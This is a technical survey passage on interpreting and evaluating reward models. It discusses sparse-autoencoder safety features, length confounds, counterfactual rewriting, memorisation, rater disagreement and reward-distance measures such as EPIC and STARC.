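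Reconstruction error has the same weakness as CKA. In the four-response example, an autoencoder could drop the preference number and still reproduce 99% of the variance. A researcher can check for this by fitting a preference probe to the leftover part, x − x̂, or by feeding the reconstruction x̂ into the reward model in place of x and seeing whether the scores change.

### Safety features and the data that teach them

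In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety features in two reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, that they had trained on about 102,000 safety preferences. They trained an autoencoder on hidden states from three-quarters of the way through each model. It had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They trained it first on states from general text, then on states from the ends of sentences in the preference data.

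To find relevant features, they added up each feature's activation over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C).

The constant C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores about 0.02. GPT-4o then rated each top-ranked feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, based on examples of text that activated it. The researchers kept the 32 features rated 5.

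They tested these features by changing the training data. They gave each preference pair a high score if the chosen response activated the safe features more, and the unsafe features less, than the rejected response did. They then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's results on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

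| Labels reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 5% at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5% selected by the reward model's scores | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5% selected by the safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features identify the pairs that teach safety, since reversing those pairs damaged little else. Removing low-scoring pairs had a smaller effect. At a 4% removal rate, the best of the five tested, safety accuracy was 94.2% for the smaller model and 96.5% for the larger, compared with 93.0% and 94.3% after removing the same number of pairs at random.

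This experiment doesn't show that the original reward model used the 32 features to compute its scores. The features could predict a property without having much influence on the output, as some did in Tiwari and colleagues' study. Deleting them from the original model's activations and measuring the change in its scores would test this.

The labels are also uncertain. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's relevance ratings with human ratings for 500 random features, and over 80% were identical. But a feature can have a correct relevance rating and a misleading description. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but the feature's score of +0.59 means it was more active in the chosen, safer responses. The feature may respond to mentions of harm in refusals.

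### Reward models built from features

SARM avoids the question of whether the score uses the features by computing the score from nothing else. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, removed all the layers above it, and attached a linear head to the features:

r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ.

They froze the autoencoder and trained the head and the remaining Llama layers on preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the version based on an 8-billion-parameter model, each response activates at most 192 of the 65,536 features, so its score is a sum of at most 192 terms.

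This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features contributed. Training the autoencoder on every token instead of the ends of sentences gave a score of 71.5.

Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. The formula guarantees that the edit affects only responses in which the feature is active, so the open question was whether those are the right responses. The comparison group is poorly suited to answering this because it combines the rejected responses to safety prompts with every response to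 other prompts, so a rise in scores for unsafe answers could go unnoticed.

GPT-4o wrote the descriptions here too, after the reward model had finished training. It described one feature with a positive weight as ethical considerations such as privacy, but one of the three published examples of text that activates the feature is just a stock invitation to ask further questions. The reward model may therefore give somewhat higher scores to responses that end politely, which would not be clear from the description.

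In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how often each autoencoder feature was active in chosen and rejected responses. They selected the 128 features most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. They kept only the features' directions, not their activations, and gave their reward head the inner product of the hidden state with each of the 256 directions. They trained the head on about 1,000 pairs per dataset, without changing the language model. The table compares different inputs to the head, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

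| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions retain nearly all the accuracy of the full state, but random directions come within three points. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on finding the right features, probably because the preference affects many directions in the state. The inner products are also harder to interpret than activations. Because the directions overlap, a hidden state can have a large inner product with the direction for refusals even when the refusal feature is inactive.

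Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more reliable on unfamiliar text. When they used each reward model to filter training data that a policy had written, the resulting policy's accuracy on SafeRLHF was 79.9% with the selected directions and 78.7% with the full state. The gaps on the other two datasets were 0.9 and 0.3 points. The differences all favor the selected directions, but they are small for test sets of roughly 1,000 examples.

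### The cost of deciding with less

Losing a direction matters only if it would have changed a decision. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure this cost directly. They consider a controller that chooses whether a language model should ask for clarification, refuse or assist. It receives a compressed input v, such as the on/off states of two autoencoder features. If L(a) is the loss from action a, then

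information gap = Σ p(v) min_a E[L(a)|v] − E[min_a L(a)].

The sum is the lowest average loss that any rule using v can achieve. The last term is the lowest average loss for a controller that knows the full situation, the applicable policy and the recorded evidence. A gap of zero means the compressed input is sufficient for these decisions, even if it omits much else. In the four-response example, if choosing the worse response has a loss of 1 and choosing the better one has a loss of 0, the topic-only model has a gap of 0.5 despite its CKA of 0.99995.

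Two requests from their data show how a gap arises. Both fall under the same policy and activate neither feature, so the controller has to treat them alike.

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricate supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller that could distinguish the requests would assist with the meeting and refuse the forgery, for an average loss of 0.05. The best a controller can do with the compressed input is refuse both, for a loss of 0.3125, which is 0.2625 higher.

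The losses come from two human raters, who scored 528 responses by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. The raters jointly resolved 100 items on which they had disagreed markedly, and Li and Shen averaged the two raters' losses for the rest. On 96 situations from policy areas not used to choose the features, the gaps were 0.117 and 0.108 for two separately trained autoencoders, even when the controller also received the policy text. On 80 other situations, some from areas used to choose the features, both gaps were about 0.035.

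Two on/off features have four combinations, enough to indicate which of three actions is best, so the problem is which distinctions the features make, not how many bits they provide. The result doesn't show why the information is missing. It may never have been in the model's activations, or it may have been lost in the autoencoder, in the choice of two features, or in reducing each feature to on or off.

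The method also separates missing information from a controller's other faults. With 16 features from a Qwen model and automatic scores instead of human ones, the information gap was 0.060. Restricting the controller to linear rules added 0.047, and imperfect fitting added 0.022. A better controller could remove both additions, but closing the information gap would require a different input. Allowing products of pairs of features, for example, reduced the 0.047 to 0.007.

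Noise in the ratings can inflate the gap. Suppose all three actions were equally good for every request. Random errors would still make one of them look best each time. The full-information calculation would pick that action's score, while the compressed one would average out the errors, so the gap would be positive even though no information was missing. Li and Shen acknowledge that minimising noisy scores can distort the gap, and their confidence intervals don't account for this error. Automatic scoring can't easily replace more raters, because its losses had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with the human ones.

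The same calculation could apply to a reward model. The actions might be to choose A, choose B or send the pair to a person, with a larger loss for choosing a harmful answer than for choosing a clumsy one. But reward scores are continuous, so nearly every pair would have its own score difference, and an unrestricted rule could memorise the best action for each pair. The gap would then be zero however much information the scores had lost. To avoid this, a researcher would have to group the differences into a few ranges or test the rule on new pairs.

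## Separating judgement from features that merely predict it

If people usually choose the longer of two responses, a representation Z that contains only the responses' lengths has information about the label Y. Mutual information includes this because it measures how well Z predicts Y, regardless of which features make the prediction possible. The surface-confound score helps identify this risk by measuring how well length alone predicts a benchmark's labels, but it doesn't measure what a model retains beyond length.

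### Equal information from length and quality

Suppose labellers try to choose the response that follows the instruction better, they succeed in 90% of pairs, and length has no effect of its own on their choice. If the better response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, the longer response still wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time.

The conditional information given length, L, is the reduction in uncertainty about the label that Z provides to someone who already knows which response is longer:

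I(Z;Y|L) = H(Y|L) − H(Y|Z,L).

| What Z contains | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;Y\|L) |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is longer | 0.17 bits | 0 bits |
| Which response is better, with random errors in 20% of pairs | 0.17 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Which response is better, without errors | 0.53 bits | 0.36 bits |

The first two representations both predict the label with 74% accuracy, but only the second adds information about the label beyond what length provides. For the third, knowing the length leaves 0.83 bits of uncertainty about the label, and also knowing which response is better reduces this by 0.36 bits, to 0.47.

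Conditioning on length also removes 0.17 bits from the third representation, which contains only quality. Length predicts quality well, so the conditional figure excludes the information about quality that length already provides. In this example, the figure therefore understates how much of the labellers' judgement the model retains.

### When people value the feature

Now suppose people want detail and choose the longer response 74% of the time for that reason. A model that represents only length still has 0.17 bits of information about the label, and 0 bits once length is known, but length is now part of the judgement. The frequencies of length and label are identical in the two cases, so a researcher needs other evidence of what people were judging. Yang and colleagues make an assumption about the intended criterion when they call length irrelevant to the reward.

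Whether people prefer a longer answer often depends on the prompt. In the earlier example, people want short answers to some prompts and long answers to others. If a model represents only which kind of answer people want for a prompt, that representation provides zero bits about the label by itself but a full bit once the lengths are known. Conditional information can therefore exceed unconditional information, and a researcher who deletes length from the hidden states may destroy the model's ability to apply a sensible rule.

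### Regression, matching and conditioning

One common approach is to regress measured features out of the hidden states before fitting a probe, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did with nine surface features. This assumes that the list of features is complete and that their traces in the states are linear. In the example, let quality and length each be +1 if they favour response A and −1 if they favour B. Their correlation is 0.6, so regressing length out of a state that stores quality leaves

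quality − 0.6 × length.

This remainder has no correlation with length, but its sign still matches that of the quality number and so indicates the longer response in 80% of pairs. A nonlinear predictor could recover the length exactly, because each combination of quality and length leaves a different remainder. Regression therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can no longer use length.

Researchers can instead test on pairs of equal length. This may leave few pairs, and it assumes that they resemble the others in every way that matters. Researchers can also keep all the pairs that the shorter response won and an equal number that the longer one won, so that choosing by length scores 50%. However, this selects pairs by their labels. In the example, labellers were wrong about 31% of the pairs that the shorter response won, compared with 3% of the others. A judge that always identifies the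 better response would agree with 90% of the original labels but only 83% of the balanced ones.

The third approach estimates the conditional information directly, as Zhang and colleagues did for length in preference datasets, but with Z in place of the text. The predictor that receives only the feature must use everything the feature offers, or the estimate will wrongly attribute some of the feature's information to Z. For instance, if the feature records only which response is longer, but the size of the difference also matters, hidden states that encode exact lengths will appear to add information about the judgement.

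### Changing one attribute at a time

These three approaches measure association, so they can't show whether a reward model's score responds to length. To test this, a researcher can change the length of a response, keep everything else the same, and score it again. Language models can do the rewriting, but they tend to change other things too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for these side effects by rewriting each response twice. They estimate the average treatment effect, the mean change in score when a response gains an attribute and nothing else changes. They ask GPT-4o to reverse the attribute, then to reverse it again. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's score.

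The method was tested on film reviews, using a reward model whose scores should not depend on whether a review starts with a vowel. Only the reviews that started with a vowel were given typos. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typos, and also scored −5.6. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, so it is zero.

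Across the dataset, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from a single rewrite became more and more negative. The naive estimate, which compares the average scores of reviews with and without the attribute, also became more and more negative.

Reber and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute and of everything the rewrite leaves unchanged. Typo correction plausibly meets the first assumption, because GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions.

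When they applied the method to several leading reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the naive estimates. They conclude that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One model had been designed to reduce several biases, including length bias, and they estimated that it had improved less than the naive comparison suggested.

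The conclusion about length depends on how the rewriter, GPT-4o, makes a response longer. It was told to change nothing else, which should produce padding, whereas naturally longer responses often contain more facts. Padding could therefore have a small effect even if long responses are strongly preferred in ordinary data. GPT-4o also didn't always follow the instruction. In one published example, it turned a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives into fuller explanations. If lengthening adds content and shortening removes it, the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the first assumption.

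Rule-based edits are more predictable. *DynaCF* (2026) uses simple substitutions and normalisation to change surface cues while keeping a response's main content, then trains reward models on the edited responses. But rules can't easily change an attribute such as helpfulness. Neither kind of edit shows what people prefer unless people also judge the edited responses.

### The part of a reward that ignores the prompt

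A score can also depend only on the response, regardless of the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on two datasets used to train it. When they replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset, the differences between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values.

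They split each difference into a prompt-free gap, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related gap, which is the remainder. To define the split, they treat the preference from each gap as a random label. The prompt-related label must have zero mutual information with the model's average preference across prompts. The prompt-free label must have no more information about the model's full preference than about that average. These conditions alone would allow a useless split in which one gap is infinitely positive and the other infinitely negative, so they also maximise the entropy of the prompt-related label.

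The solution turns out to be simple. The prompt-free gap is the number d for which

average over prompts of σ(gap with that prompt − d) = 1/2.

For example, suppose the chosen response leads by 4 points with its own prompt and by 1 point with each of two other prompts, all equally weighted. Subtracting d = 1.84 leaves 2.16, −0.84 and −0.84, which give preference probabilities of about 90%, 30% and 30%. These average 50%, so the prompt-free gap is 1.84 and the prompt-related gap is 2.16. The average falls as d rises, so a binary search can find d without training another model. A single extreme prompt has limited influence on d. If the 4-point lead became 40, the mean gap would rise from 2 to 14, but d would rise only to 2.10.

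The result depends on the prompt weights. Ideally, each prompt's weight reflects how likely it is to produce these two responses. If the probabilities are unavailable, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others. In the example, d could then be anywhere from 1 to 4, and if the original prompt had 100% of the weight, the whole gap would be classified as prompt-free.

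A prompt-free gap can be correct, since an incoherent response is worse than a clear one for almost any prompt. The prompt-related gap can also include shortcuts, such as a bonus for repeating words from the question.

Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training data. At each step, they train on pairs whose prompt-free gap is below a moving threshold and return the rest to the pool for a limited number of later attempts. This prioritises pairs in which the response-only preference is weak or favours the rejected response.

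The method was tested on SHP data in which the longer response won 80% of pairs. Ordinary training raised the prompt-free gap for pairs where the longer response won and lowered it for the others, as a growing preference for longer responses would. Prioritised training kept the prompt-free gaps close to zero and raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%.

Another test added reversed pairs whose prompts asked for a response that was as long or as short as possible. With these pairs, ordinary training scored 46.4% and prioritised training 51.6%, compared with 52.0% for training without them. Prioritised training recovered most of the loss, but it gave priority to the original pairs, so it may have succeeded partly by training less on the added ones. The result is weak evidence that the model learned how an instruction about length should change the preference.

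With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 72% to 82%. RRM, a method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data, reached 77%. After direct preference optimisation, the policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 30.5% with the ordinary reward model, 39.5% with RRM and 40.6% with prioritised training. The difference between the last two is within the variation across runs.

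Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as a score, because real reward models may not divide into two parts that add up.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model that favours long responses can still get its training pairs right by memorising the exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter reward model on different groups of users. Each user's pairs were in the training data for 20 copies and absent for the other 5. For each pair,

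counterfactual memorisation = average probability of the person's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it wasn't.

If copies of the model trained on a pair give the person's choice a probability of 95% and the other copies give it 40%, the pair's memorisation score is 0.55. A pair with 95% and 93% scores only 0.02, because copies that weren't trained on it predict the choice almost as well. Probes on a reward model's hidden states therefore need test pairs that the reward model wasn't trained on, or they may recover memorised labels.

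The study used two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked to 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100, which gave 57,900 pairs. In the English part of Community Alignment, about 770 people chose the best of four responses, all from the same model, which gave 137,000 pairs.

Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the reward models' results from features of each pair and calculated how much each group of features contributed to the network's predictions. The table shows the average size of these contributions, separately for pairs in the training data (seen) and pairs left out of it (unseen).

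| Features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Community, seen | Community, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | | |
| The user's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The strength of the preference matters much more for seen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that reward models memorise easy pairs unnecessarily and should memorise close or controversial ones instead. But the PRISM training loss explicitly required larger score differences for stronger preferences, which is a simpler explanation for that result. The Community Alignment loss didn't require this, but the researchers had to estimate preference strength in that dataset from prompts that several users had answered. It's also unclear whether memorising close pairs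 would be better, since their labels are more likely to be noise.

The second finding concerns how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote a response. The reward models favoured the styles of certain models, largely those that users preferred, and had to memorise cases where a less popular model won. In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education, although the reward models were never given users' education directly. Nearly all of these users came from a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English proficiency or choice of topics. They suspect that the reward models learned traces of the recruitment round, but education and recruitment overlap too much to separate their effects.

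Length and complexity contributed about twice as much for unseen pairs as for training pairs. The reward models apply a general preference for longer, more complex responses to new pairs, and memorise training pairs that contradict it. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the chosen response was typically brief, sometimes a single word. The models likewise favour responses that comply, and memorise cases where people preferred a refusal.

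All these findings are associations, and the estimates for unseen data are noisy because there were only five copies per pair. A smaller experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one. Reward models that stop earlier may therefore memorise less.

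## Why measures suited to perceptual features fail for human judgements

Probes work well for features such as which animal a photograph shows. The pixels determine whether the animal is a cat, and nearly everyone who looks will agree. The right answer doesn't change over time, and a researcher can replace the cat with a dog without changing the background. If a good probe can't detect the cat from a model's hidden states, the information is probably missing or hard to extract.

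Preferences between two responses don't fully meet any of these conditions, and each failure leads to a different measurement error.

| Condition | How it fails for preferences | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| The input determines the answer | The choice also depends on who is choosing | Blaming the model for losing information that was never in the text |
| Observers agree | Raters want different things | Mistaking a disputed pair for a tie, or the majority's view for everyone's |
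| Researchers can change the feature alone | A more helpful response is often longer too | Crediting the model with a judgement when it relies on a surface feature |
| The target stays the same | "Better" means different things in different datasets, and scores have no common zero | Mistaking a change of target for a loss of information |

For example, Mukherjee and Sitaram's LLMBar probe did much worse on RewardBench 2, although probes trained on RewardBench 2 did well. The judges' activations still contained the relevant information, but the target differed between the two benchmarks.

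### Two groups who want opposite things

Suppose half of all raters always choose the shorter response and the other half always choose the longer one. Response A is shorter in half of the pairs, and a random rater labels each pair. A model's hidden state Z records which response is shorter, along with everything else either group cares about.

Whichever response is shorter, raters choose it half the time, so the pooled labels are coin flips:

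I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

If the dataset also records each rater's group, G, the choice becomes fully predictable:

I(Z;Y|G) = H(Y|G) − H(Y|Z,G) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

A stronger probe or a larger sample can't raise the first figure, because the text contains no information about who will read it. The full text X also has zero information about the pooled label, so every representation is sufficient for that label, even an empty one.

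If 70% of raters want brevity, the pooled information rises to 0.12 bits, while the information conditional on the rater is still one bit. A probe that always picks the shorter response is then 70% accurate, but it is wrong for every rater in the minority.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built a similar case from UltraFeedback's scores. One simulated user always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, and the researchers removed pairs on which the two agreed. A Bradley–Terry reward model based on GPT-2 was right on 49.84% of the remaining pairs. Their own method, which summarises a few of a user's other choices as a vector and uses it to score responses, was right on 74.75%. That accuracy implies at least about 0.18 bits of information per label if the labels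 are balanced.

Removing the agreed pairs made a pooled score near 50% almost inevitable, so this experiment shows how large the error can be but not how common it is. The error can easily go unnoticed, as in another dataset from the same paper, where two simulated users agreed about the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the two in between. The pooled reward model scored 95% on the whole dataset but 63% on the disputed pairs.

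### How reward models score disputed pairs

Real raters often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously published only combined ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers called a pair disputed if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. Raters disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

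They also read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes, and could assign more than one cause to a pair. The level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%. More careful reading might therefore resolve some of the disagreement, but most of it reflects what people want.

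The table compares how a reward model and an LLM judge treated agreed and disputed pairs of responses. The reward model learned to predict combined helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. A pair is strongly disputed if some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

| Type of pair | Reward model's average score gap (HelpSteer2) | How often the judge named a winner (MultiPref) |
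|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 1.57 | 73.1% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% |
| Disputed | 1.22 | 73.8% |
| Strongly disputed | 1.34 | 76.0% |

Both treated disputed pairs more like agreed preferences than like ties. The judge did somewhat better on HelpSteer2, where it named a winner in 57.3% of disputed pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores can pick out strongly disputed pairs, which would still make the model useful here. Reward models that output a single score did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label didn't help.

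Even with a perfectly fitted single score for each response, a gap of zero has to represent both a tie and an evenly split vote. Predicting a mean and a spread for each response can separate the two cases. In the researchers' version, a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more counts as a significant preference. If the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call the pair a tie and 23% will significantly prefer each response.

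This model reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy at predicting raters' choices was 66.4% and 68.4%, almost the same as the 66.3% and 68.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a reward model has kept any information about disagreement. A model that predicted the probability of each of the five possible ratings did best on HelpSteer2, but its AUROC of 0.65 is still a weak signal.

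### Predicting a distribution or a person

A mean and a spread can describe one broad peak of opinion but not two separate ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid assuming a shape for the distribution of ratings. They freeze a conventionally trained reward model and replace its scalar head with a small diffusion network. This network starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the reward model's hidden state, to produce a set of ratings. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible ratings of the same response.

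The researchers compared these samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, which use a scale from 0 to 4. Raters' helpfulness scores were at least two points apart for 43% of responses. Turning the predicted distribution into the human one required moving ratings by 0.80 points on average, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline was closer to the human distribution on two other measures of distance.

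The network's samples also split into separate clusters more often when people disagreed. They split for 63.2% of the responses that received both high and low helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other. Some of the splits in the second group may be correct, because if a fifth of all people would rate a response badly, four random raters would include none of them 41% of the time. Others may come from the training method. The network is trained on one set of target ratings per response, so it learns how ratings vary among responses with similar hidden states. That variation includes differences in quality that the hidden state doesn't capture, as well as differences between people.

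A distribution shows that people disagree, but not who wants what. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person h a separate set of weights on shared features:

r_h(x,y) = w_h · φ(x,y).

The features φ are learned during training from labels that identify the rater. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights w_h are fitted, using logistic regression on a few of that person's choices. This produces a personal probe, which has 32 weights in the main comparison.

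In a test with simulated users, each user liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten labelled pairs per user, the method predicted the choices of 500 new users about 70% of the time. Refitting the last layer of a reward model trained on pooled labels did no better than leaving that model unchanged.

Barreto and colleagues infer that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture how people differ. If they are right, pooled training would be unlikely to produce the hidden state in the two-group example, which keeps everything both groups care about. But the pooled model's last layer has far more than 32 weights, and ten pairs may be too few to fit them. The researchers suggest that other methods failed in the same test because they had too many parameters. Giving the pooled model's probe several hundred labels from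 each user would show whether the information is missing or just takes more labels to learn. In another experiment, which used existing reward models in place of people, the shared features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

The study also derives a limit on how far the training loss can be from the loss for the whole population. With a fixed group of raters, collecting more labels from each one never brings this limit to zero, because the group may be unrepresentative. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is lowest when every label comes from a newly drawn rater. Learning what one person wants takes several labels from that person, so a dataset for learning about both the population and individuals needs many raters and more than one label from each.

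### Why agreement between raters is not a ceiling

Perception researchers use the differences between observers to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve. Suppose people rate how similar pairs of objects look, and the average ratings from two random halves of the group correlate at 0.64. If each average is a shared perception plus independent noise of the same size, a model that reproduced the shared perception exactly would correlate with either half at √0.64 = 0.8. A model that reached 0.76 would have little room to improve.

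Reward models can predict preference labels more accurately than two raters agree with each other. For HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63%, but fully trained reward models reach 72–75% on the same data. The agreement rate is therefore not a ceiling on accuracy.

If every rater independently reports a shared answer with probability p, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

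p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63, so p = 0.755.

A model that always gave the shared answer would match a single rater's label 75.5% of the time. A second rater would match that label less often, because the second rater also makes errors.

At the other extreme, everyone might agree on 26% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two raters would again agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%), but no model could predict a random rater's choice more than 63% of the time. For raters drawn at random from one population, the ceiling is always between these two values, so it is never lower than the agreement rate.

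Even the upper value applies only to labels from a new, random rater. A benchmark's labels are fixed, and the ceiling depends on how its developers made them. If each label is the majority vote of five raters who are each right 75.5% of the time, a perfect model would match 90% of the labels. If one consistent person supplied every label, a model could learn that person's taste and match nearly all of them, even if a second person would often disagree.

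Discarding disputed items also raises the ceiling on a model's agreement with people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had two people score each answer to a set of Korean questions from 1 to 5. The two scores were the same or one point apart in 83.85% of cases, and the researchers dropped the rest. They then paired answers that scored above 3 with answers that scored 2 or less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the higher-scoring answer in 89.11% of pairs. The two percentages come from different tasks, and the filtering left pairs with a clear difference in quality, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is more reliable than people.

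### Scores with no common zero

An object's size has a unit and a zero, so anyone can compare sizes across photographs. Scores fitted to comparisons have no fixed zero, because only the differences between them affect the predictions. Xing proves that scores that exactly fit a connected set of comparisons are unique only up to an added constant. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary constant, so the scores can't be compared across prompts.

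Two reward models can therefore make identical predictions and still look like opposites, as in this example.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better response | 3 | −1 |
| Prompt 1, worse response | 2 | −2 |
| Prompt 2, better response | −1 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, worse response | −2 | 2 |

Both models prefer the better response by one point on every prompt, but their raw scores have a correlation of −0.88. Differences between prompts make up 94% of the variance in each model's scores, although they don't affect which response either model prefers. A probe trained to reproduce the raw scores could therefore explain most of the variance without learning anything about which response is better. Subtracting each prompt's average score leaves scores of ±0.5 in both models, and their correlation becomes 1.

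For sequences of actions, a reward function can change by more than a constant without affecting the best behaviour. Suppose it adds a bonus when the agent reaches a good position and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The reward for moving from s to s′ then changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a potential assigned to each position and γ is the discount rate. Along a sequence, these additions cancel except at the ends, so the best policy stays the same. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by such an addition and a positive scale factor.

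Their measure of distance, EPIC, has two steps. The first converts each reward function R to a standard form,

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + average of [γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where the capital letters are positions and actions drawn at random. The averages cancel any potential, much as subtracting the mean cancels a prompt's constant. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites. Using the same conversion, the two models in the table are 0.97 apart before subtracting each prompt's average and 0 apart afterwards.

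Gleave and colleagues prove that when the EPIC distance between two reward functions is small enough, the best policy for one also does well under the other, provided the randomly drawn moves cover those the policies make. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include moves that are impossible in the training environment, since these may become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that using such moves means evaluating learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

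*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the ordinary distance between two reward functions misleads. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes that distance very large but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders. STARC distances put each reward function in a standard form, divide it by its size, and then measure the difference. The standard form also ignores changes that leave the average reward for each action the same.

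A STARC distance gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss from improving a policy according to the wrong reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither limit under their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies and not just the best ones. Calculating a STARC distance, however, requires knowing how the environment responds to each action. This is easy when a model writes a single response, because each token is added to the text.

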